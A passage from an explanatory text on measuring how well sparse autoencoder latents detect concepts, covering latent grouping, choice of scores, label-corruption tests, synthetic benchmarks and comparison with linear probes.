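4. Calculate the F1 of the enlarged group against the original labels, counting the group as firing when any member fires.
5. If F1 has risen, keep the latent and return to step 2. If not, discard it and stop. Also stop when the group reaches a chosen maximum size.

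F0.5 is a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision:

F0.5 = 1.25 TP / (1.25 TP + 0.25 FN + FP)

Precision matters more in this choice because later members can find the contexts that one latent misses, but they cannot remove its false positives.

In the first round, A has the highest score for colour, 0.88, just ahead of D with 0.87. The list then shrinks to the 320 colour words that A misses. C fires on 240 of these and scores 0.88. D fires on only 35 and scores 0.06, because its firings on colour words that A already covers now count as false positives. Adding C raises the group's F1 from 0.79 to 0.93.

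Eighty colour words remain. Suppose the 35 that D would have added were all uses of "red", so C has already covered them and D scores 0. B now has the highest score, at only about 0.01. Adding B would lower the group's F1 to about 0.3, so the algorithm discards it and stops with A and C.

The stopping rule can end the search too early. If the top-scoring latent fails to raise F1, the algorithm does not try the next one, which might have helped. It also considers only one latent at a time, so it can miss a pair that would work well together but are unremarkable alone. These limits are common in greedy methods, which are used because checking every possible group would take far too long.

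### What groups gained in practice

Klotz and colleagues tested groups of up to three latents on their labelled photographs of birds and everyday scenes. The groups matched the labels better than single latents did for all four types of SAE, on both datasets and with both vision models. Selecting for F0.5 generally worked better than selecting for F1. With F1, the first latent gave a good score, but adding more latents soon stopped improving it.

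The gain came from choosing complementary latents, not from using more of them. On the everyday scenes, grouping the ten latents with the highest individual F1 gave an adjusted score (F1 above the untrained baseline) of 0.08 for Matryoshka SAEs with 256 latents and 0.16 for those with 2,048. The step-by-step method, limited to ten latents, scored 0.34 and 0.40. Adding latents that do well individually, without checking what each contributes to the group, mostly adds false positives.

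Even with a limit of 20 latents per group, half of the 312 bird attributes had groups of five or fewer, and very few had more than ten. Klotz and colleagues suggest that an SAE has not properly learned an attribute that needs so many. Average scores levelled off at about three latents, which is why they chose a limit of three.

Groups of latents still scored far below linear probes on the bird attributes. Some of the missing information may be in latents that the search did not combine well, but the probes also use the full activations, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

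The edited images described earlier show that a group can react to changes that should not affect it. When the editor changed one attribute of a bird, the groups for other attributes switched on or off in 21% of cases, compared with 12% for the everyday scenes. Klotz and colleagues regard this as low, and imperfect edits may explain some of it, but 21% is high for a detector of a single attribute.

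Searching for groups also increases the risk of a lucky match. An SAE with 16,384 latents has about 134 million possible pairs. The step-by-step search examines only a small fraction of them, but it still adapts to the data at every step. The tester therefore has to choose the whole group on the selection set and score it once on the test set.

### Any member or every member

Each group so far fires when any of its latents fires. This suits a split, in which each latent covers part of the concept, but not a concept that combines two properties. Klotz and colleagues motivate their method with "striped belly", which an SAE might represent with one latent for stripes and another for bellies. A group that fires when either does would also fire on striped wings and plain bellies. The attribute is present only when both latents fire, and even then the stripes might be on the wings.

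Zhang and colleagues define groups in this stricter way, requiring every member to fire. Adding a latent to such a group can lower recall but never raise it, the opposite of a group that needs only one member to fire. If A and B share 670 colour words, requiring both gives a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.67. These scores hardly differ from those of A alone, because A is already precise. The stricter rule helps when each latent is too broad in a different way.

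A simple example shows why neither rule works for every concept. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. Suppose the activations lie on a line, with the concept at 0 and other contexts at −2 and 2. A latent that fires above −1 and another that fires below 1 isolate the concept if both must fire, but no group of latents can isolate it if one firing is enough. Now suppose the concept is at −2 and 2 and the other contexts are at 0. A latent that fires below −1 and another that fires above 1 isolate the concept if either may fire, but no group can if all must fire.

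Zhang and colleagues prove the general condition for groups in which every latent must fire. For a finite dataset, suitable ReLU latents can exist only if no context without the concept lies within the concept's convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the concept's contexts. For groups in which one firing is enough, the same reasoning with the roles swapped shows that no context with the concept may lie within the convex hull of the contexts without it. A trained SAE may lack suitable latents even when these conditions hold. The conditions also do not apply directly to TopK SAEs, because whether a latent fires there depends on other latents as well as on its own boundary.

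## Combining the measurements and checking the score itself

Recall, precision and overlap describe different properties of a latent, but ranking many latents or comparing two SAEs usually requires a single score. Researchers use several such scores, which can rank the same latents differently. The table gives seven of them for colour latents A and B on the test set of 100,000 tokens. The calculations treat all of A's firings as equally strong and use activations of 0.5, 2 and 6 for B's weak, medium and strong firings, as before.

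| Score | Latent A | Latent B | Uses activation strength | Depends on base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.79 | 0.32 | No | Yes |
| Jaccard index | 0.65 | 0.19 | No | Yes |
| F0.5 | 0.88 | 0.23 | No | Yes |
| F2 | 0.72 | 0.53 | No | Yes |
| Correlation with the label | 0.80 | 0.78 | Yes | Yes |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.84 | 0.97 | Order only | No |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.65 | 0.72 | Order only | Yes |

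F1 and the Jaccard index rank latents in the same order, but their averages can rank SAEs differently. Suppose the best latents for two concepts have F1 scores of 0.60 and 0.50 in one SAE, and 0.95 and 0.10 in another. The first SAE has the higher average F1 (0.55 versus 0.53), but the second has the higher average Jaccard index (0.48 versus 0.38), because the Jaccard index rises faster than F1 as a match approaches perfect.

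F0.5 and F2 belong to a family of scores that weight recall and precision differently:

F_β = (1 + β²) TP / ((1 + β²) TP + β² FN + FP)

A β above 1 gives recall more weight than precision, and a β below 1 does the reverse. Latent B scores higher than latent A only when β is above about 3.2, so even someone who cares much more about recall might prefer A. As with the threshold, the tester should choose β before seeing the results.

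Correlation here means the Pearson correlation between the latent's activation and a label of 0 or 1. If the tester records only whether the latent fired, B's correlation drops from 0.78 to 0.42, because its many weak false positives then count as much as its strong true positives. Correlation also depends on the base rate. B's correlation calculated from firings alone would rise to 0.91 on a balanced test set.

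The two areas summarise a latent's performance across all thresholds. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, and the area under it is the AUC described earlier. Recall is calculated only from the positives and the false-positive rate only from the negatives, so the base rate doesn't affect the AUC. B can therefore have an AUC of 0.97 and a precision of 0.19.

The precision-recall curve also favours B. Raising the threshold removes most of B's false positives, but no threshold recovers the 320 colour words on which A's activation is zero. Even if A activated more strongly on every true positive than on any false positive, the area under its curve would be only 0.68. This area is a good summary when the threshold can be chosen freely, but F1 is more relevant to a claim about when the latent fires because it describes the threshold in use.

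### Removing and adding labels

A useful score should fall when the concept is wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores for this by corrupting the labels. Their missing labels test removes each positive label with probability one half, which imitates a concept that is too narrow. Their extra labels test relabels random negatives as positive until the number of positives has doubled, which imitates a concept that is too broad.

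They ran both tests on neurons and probes from vision and language models, and on simulated units that match a concept exactly. They rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1 and counted a unit as a success if its score fell by more than 0.001. A score passes if more than 90% of units are successes in every test.

The simulated case shows why some scores fail. Suppose a latent fires on exactly the contexts that contain a concept, which are a share γ of the dataset. Removing half of the labels turns half of its true positives into false positives:

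TP = γ/2, FP = γ/2, FN = 0

Recall stays at 1 because the latent still fires on every remaining positive. Precision falls to 1/2, F1 to 2/3 and the Jaccard index to 1/2, however rare the concept is. For a latent with only two activation values, the AUC is the average of recall and the share of negatives on which the latent is silent. The false-positive rate is now (γ/2) / (1 − γ/2), so

AUC = 1 − γ / (2(2 − γ))

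If half of a concept's labels are wrong, the AUC falls by 0.17 when half of the contexts contain the concept, by 0.0025 when 1% do, and by 0.00025 when 0.1% do. These errors therefore have almost no effect on the AUC for a rare concept.

Doubling the number of positive labels leaves precision at 1, because the latent still fires only on positives, but lowers recall to 1/2. F1 falls to 2/3 again, and the AUC falls to 0.75.

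The next table shows how often the score fell on real units. Oikarinen and colleagues use the opposite convention for precision and recall, so the table renames their measures to match the convention used here.

| Score | Original name | Labels removed | Labels added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
| Recall | Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| F1 | F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
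| Jaccard index | IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Correlation | Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| Area under the ROC curve | Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fails |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | Inverse AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% | Borderline |
| Difference in mean activation | MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fails |
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |

Precision alone cannot reveal that a concept is too broad, and recall alone cannot reveal that it is too narrow. The area under the precision-recall curve is borderline because it failed in one simulated case, where about half the inputs contained the concept. Doubling the number of positive labels in that case makes nearly every input positive, so any ranking has high precision. This is unlikely to matter for the rare concepts people usually look for in SAEs. The other two scores that passed were cosine similarity and a version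 of the precision-recall area that uses the concept to predict the unit.

A good score can also fail because of how the tester samples the data. Correlation passed on random samples, but when half of the sample came from the strongest activations, it fell for only 60% of units in the extra labels test. Some automated methods for scoring explanations use this kind of sample to reduce labelling. Weighting the sampled contexts by how common they are, as in the section on precision, removes the bias.

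Real mistakes in a concept are rarely random, so Oikarinen and colleagues also repeated the tests with real categories, replacing an image class with the next broader class in a standard hierarchy or with its largest subclass. F1 fell for 99.8% of units with the broader class and 92% with the narrower one, close to the results with random labels.

Passing these tests is a minimum requirement and does not make F1 comparable between datasets with different base rates. Their formulas imply that adding random positive labels raises F1 for a latent poor enough that its false-positive rate is more than half its F1. For example, a latent that fires on every token has an F1 of 0.02 when 1% of tokens are positive and 0.04 when 2% are.

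Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the scores on units whose concepts they knew, mostly neurons in the final layer of a classifier. They measured how well each score ranked correct pairs of unit and concept above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best at 0.88, while F1 and the Jaccard index both reached 0.81. Part of this advantage may not carry over to SAEs. Ordinary neurons have no natural firing threshold, so computing F1 required an arbitrary cutoff, whereas an SAE latent is exactly zero on most inputs. Reporting correlation alongside F1 is still worthwhile, because a large difference between them suggests activation strength matters, as it does for latent B.

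### Scores on untrained SAEs

A score for a whole SAE should also be higher for a trained SAE than for a meaningless one. Klotz and colleagues checked five scores this way, using CLIP's activations on their photographs of birds and everyday scenes. They compared trained SAEs with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations. Two of the five scores were their own TAPAScore and their matching score, which they used without its adjustment for untrained SAEs. The other three were as follows.

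- CKNNA measures whether inputs that are close together in the network's activations stay close together in the SAE's latents.
- The MonoSemanticity score (MS) measures how similar the images that strongly activate a latent are to each other.
- The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) uses a trained predictor to measure how latents relate to labelled attributes.

Only the matching score and TAPAScore clearly separated trained SAEs from both random activations and an untrained SAE on both datasets. MS changed little on either dataset. FMS separated the conditions on the everyday scenes but changed little on the birds. CKNNA fell for random activations but was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones, probably because random weights can preserve the distances between inputs without giving any latent a meaning.

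The comparison is somewhat unfair to MS and FMS, which are meant for single latents, because Klotz and colleagues averaged them over the whole SAE. The average could hide a few excellent latents. Still, the comparison shows that a high average on either score is weak evidence that an SAE has learned concepts.

### Testing on data with known features

Human labels record what people see in an image or text, which may differ from what the network represents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid this problem by building artificial activations from features that they define themselves. Each activation vector x is a sum of the features present:

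x = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength (zero when the feature is absent), and b is a constant vector. The 16,384 directions lie in a 768-dimensional space, so they overlap. About 34 features are present at a time, and some features appear much more often than others.

The features also have some of the structure that causes problems in real SAEs. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 form trees in which a specific feature can occur only when its more general parent does, just as "dog" implies "animal". Two features with the same parent cannot occur together. There are also weak random correlations between features.

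The researchers trained five types of SAE on this data, each with 4,096 latents and 200 million training examples. They matched each latent to the feature closest to its decoder direction, then measured how well the latent's firing predicted that feature. Since the matching did not use firing, it did not inflate F1 in the way described earlier.

No SAE came close to a perfect score. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88. As L0 rose from 15 to 45, recall increased and precision fell, the same trade-off as in the first-letter study.

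SAEs that reconstructed activations well did not always detect features well. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to explain the remaining part of the activation, had the best reconstructions but poor F1 scores. When the researchers increased the overlap between feature directions, these SAEs reconstructed the activations even better, but their F1 scores fell. In another experiment, making each feature's strength vary more improved the match between decoder directions and true features but lowered F1 for every type of SAE. Weak occurrences of a feature are hard to distinguish from the overlap of other features, so a latent can have nearly the right direction and still fire on the wrong inputs.

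Linear probes trained on the same kind of data had an average precision of 0.980, a recall of 0.968 and an F1 of 0.974. Their average AUC was 0.9999, almost the maximum, even though they still made errors that lowered their F1. The gap of about 0.09 in F1 between the probes and the best SAEs may be partly due to the setup. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned a threshold for each probe to maximise its F1, but used a threshold of zero for every latent. They also tested the probes on the 4,096 most frequent features, which may differ from those that the latents matched.

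Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a lower-bound test. SAEs rely on the assumption that concepts are directions, so an SAE that fails on data where this is true by construction is unlikely to succeed in a language model. This is a reasonable argument for using the benchmark to compare types of SAE, especially as it reproduces several patterns from real models. The benchmark is less useful for predicting how well any one latent will perform, because nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, and some concepts may not be single directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge these limits and warn that real networks may have properties that nobody has thought to simulate.

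Testers can also use synthetic data to check the test procedure. They can run the whole search and scoring process on it, then compare the selected latent's reported recall with its recall on a much larger sample.

### Comparison with a linear probe

A linear probe is the natural alternative to a latent, because both use the network's activations and a tester who can measure recall already has the labels needed to train a probe. In the first-letter study, probes did better, but spelling is an unusually simple concept. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes with latents on 113 datasets covering a wide range of tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

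The experiments mainly used Gemma 2 9B, with up to 1,024 training examples per dataset. The SAE method selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the network's activations, including an ordinary logistic regression and a small neural network. The SAE method could combine many latents, which gave it an advantage over any single latent.

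To avoid the winner's curse, the researchers chose the method with the highest AUC on validation data for each dataset, then measured its AUC on separate test data. They did this with and without SAE classifiers among the options. The SAE classifiers had the highest validation AUC on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including them slightly lowered the average test AUC.

The researchers expected SAEs to help more when the data was poor, so they also tried training sets with as few as two examples, unequal class sizes, and up to half the labels flipped. The SAE classifiers gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions, and they often did worse than logistic regression on eight datasets where the test text differed from the training text.

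One of those eight shows that a latent can score well and still be narrower than the concept. The best latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text. When the researchers translated the text into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 and the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all, so "mentions of a living room in English" would have been a more accurate description.

A fair baseline also needs access to the same tokens as the latent. Classifiers that used only the last token's SAE latents beat the standard methods on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6% in a test on 60 datasets, but the standard methods still used only the last token. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7% when the researchers added a baseline probe that learns which tokens to attend to.

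Kantamneni and colleagues used AUC throughout. AUC fails the missing labels test for rare concepts, but this is less of a problem for their results because at least 5% of the examples were positive even in their most unbalanced tests.

They also noted that even an SAE with perfect features might not help a classifier much, and suggested studying cases where the true features are known. The later results from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso partly address this. Latents did worse than probes even though every feature was a direction, so at least some of the gap probably comes from flaws in the SAEs.

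### What losing to a probe means

If the colour probe from the earlier example has 60 false positives, its F1 is 0.94, compared with 0.79 for latent A, so the probe is the better choice for detecting colour.

Together, latents A and C have an F1 of 0.93, almost as high as the probe's, so most of the gap between latent A and the probe comes from the way the SAE divides colour between latents. If no group of latents came close to the probe, it could mean that the SAE had failed to reconstruct some of the information, or had spread it over too many latents to be useful.

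A latent could still have an advantage if the labels are wrong, because a probe trained on them learns their mistakes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fires on ungrammatical sentences and tested it on a grammar dataset. They had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with the original labels on 25% of them. On these sentences, the latent agreed with the majority more often than a logistic regression probe did.

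This is weaker evidence than it seems. With only two possible labels, a classifier is right about a mislabelled sentence exactly when it disagrees with the original label. A classifier that follows the labels less closely will therefore do better on those sentences, even if it is no better at judging grammar. The latent and the logistic regression had about the same accuracy overall, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

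The stronger case for SAEs is that they can suggest concepts nobody has labelled. A probe needs labels, so someone has to think of the concept first. An SAE learns its latents without labels, and even a latent with low recall can draw attention to a concept. A researcher can then label examples and train a probe to detect it properly.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished human texts from ChatGPT texts in a dataset with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation, so it was a poor detector of AI writing. It did lead the researchers to notice that the ChatGPT texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a full stop, while the human texts were more likely to end in a space.

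They later showed that an ordinary probe could have given the same clue, because it also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text. A claim that SAEs are useful for discovery therefore needs its own baselines. But they also point out that a probe gives only one direction per task, while an SAE can separate several influences for a person to inspect one by one. All their datasets were labeled, so the comparison doesn't show how well SAEs find concepts that nobody was looking for.

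### What to report about a latent

A reader can judge a claim about a latent only if the tester explains how they got the score. The table gives an invented example for latent A, including invented baseline scores. The intervals account for similar words in the same document.

| Item | Entry for latent A |
|---|---|
| Concept | Words that name a colour, including "gold" and "silver" but excluding surnames such as "Brown" |
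| Unit | One token, with the label on the last token of a split word |
| Threshold | Activation above zero, fixed before the test |
| Base rate | 1% (1,000 of 100,000 tokens of ordinary text) |
| Search | 16,384 latents from one layer, compared by F1 on the selection set |
| Data split | By document, with near-copies kept together and the test set used once |
| Recall | 0.68 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.74), but 0.05 for "red" and 0 for "gold" and "silver" |
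| Precision | 0.94 (95% interval 0.92 to 0.97) |
| Runners-up | D has a Jaccard index of 0.84 with A and adds 35 colour words; C has an index of 0.01 and raises recall to 0.92 |
| Baselines | F1 of 0.94 for a linear probe, 0.25 for the best latent of an untrained SAE and 0.03 for the best latent with shuffled labels, against 0.79 for A |

The report should also identify the SAE, its layer and its L0, since the same concept may have a different latent in another SAE. If the tester revised the concept or tried other latents on the test set, they should note this in the entries for the concept and the search. The report should include the latent's score on the selection set as well.

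It also helps to report the counts of true and false positives and negatives, so that readers can calculate any score that depends only on whether the latent fires, under either convention for precision and recall. They can also estimate precision at a different base rate, as long as the latent's recall and false-positive rate stay the same.
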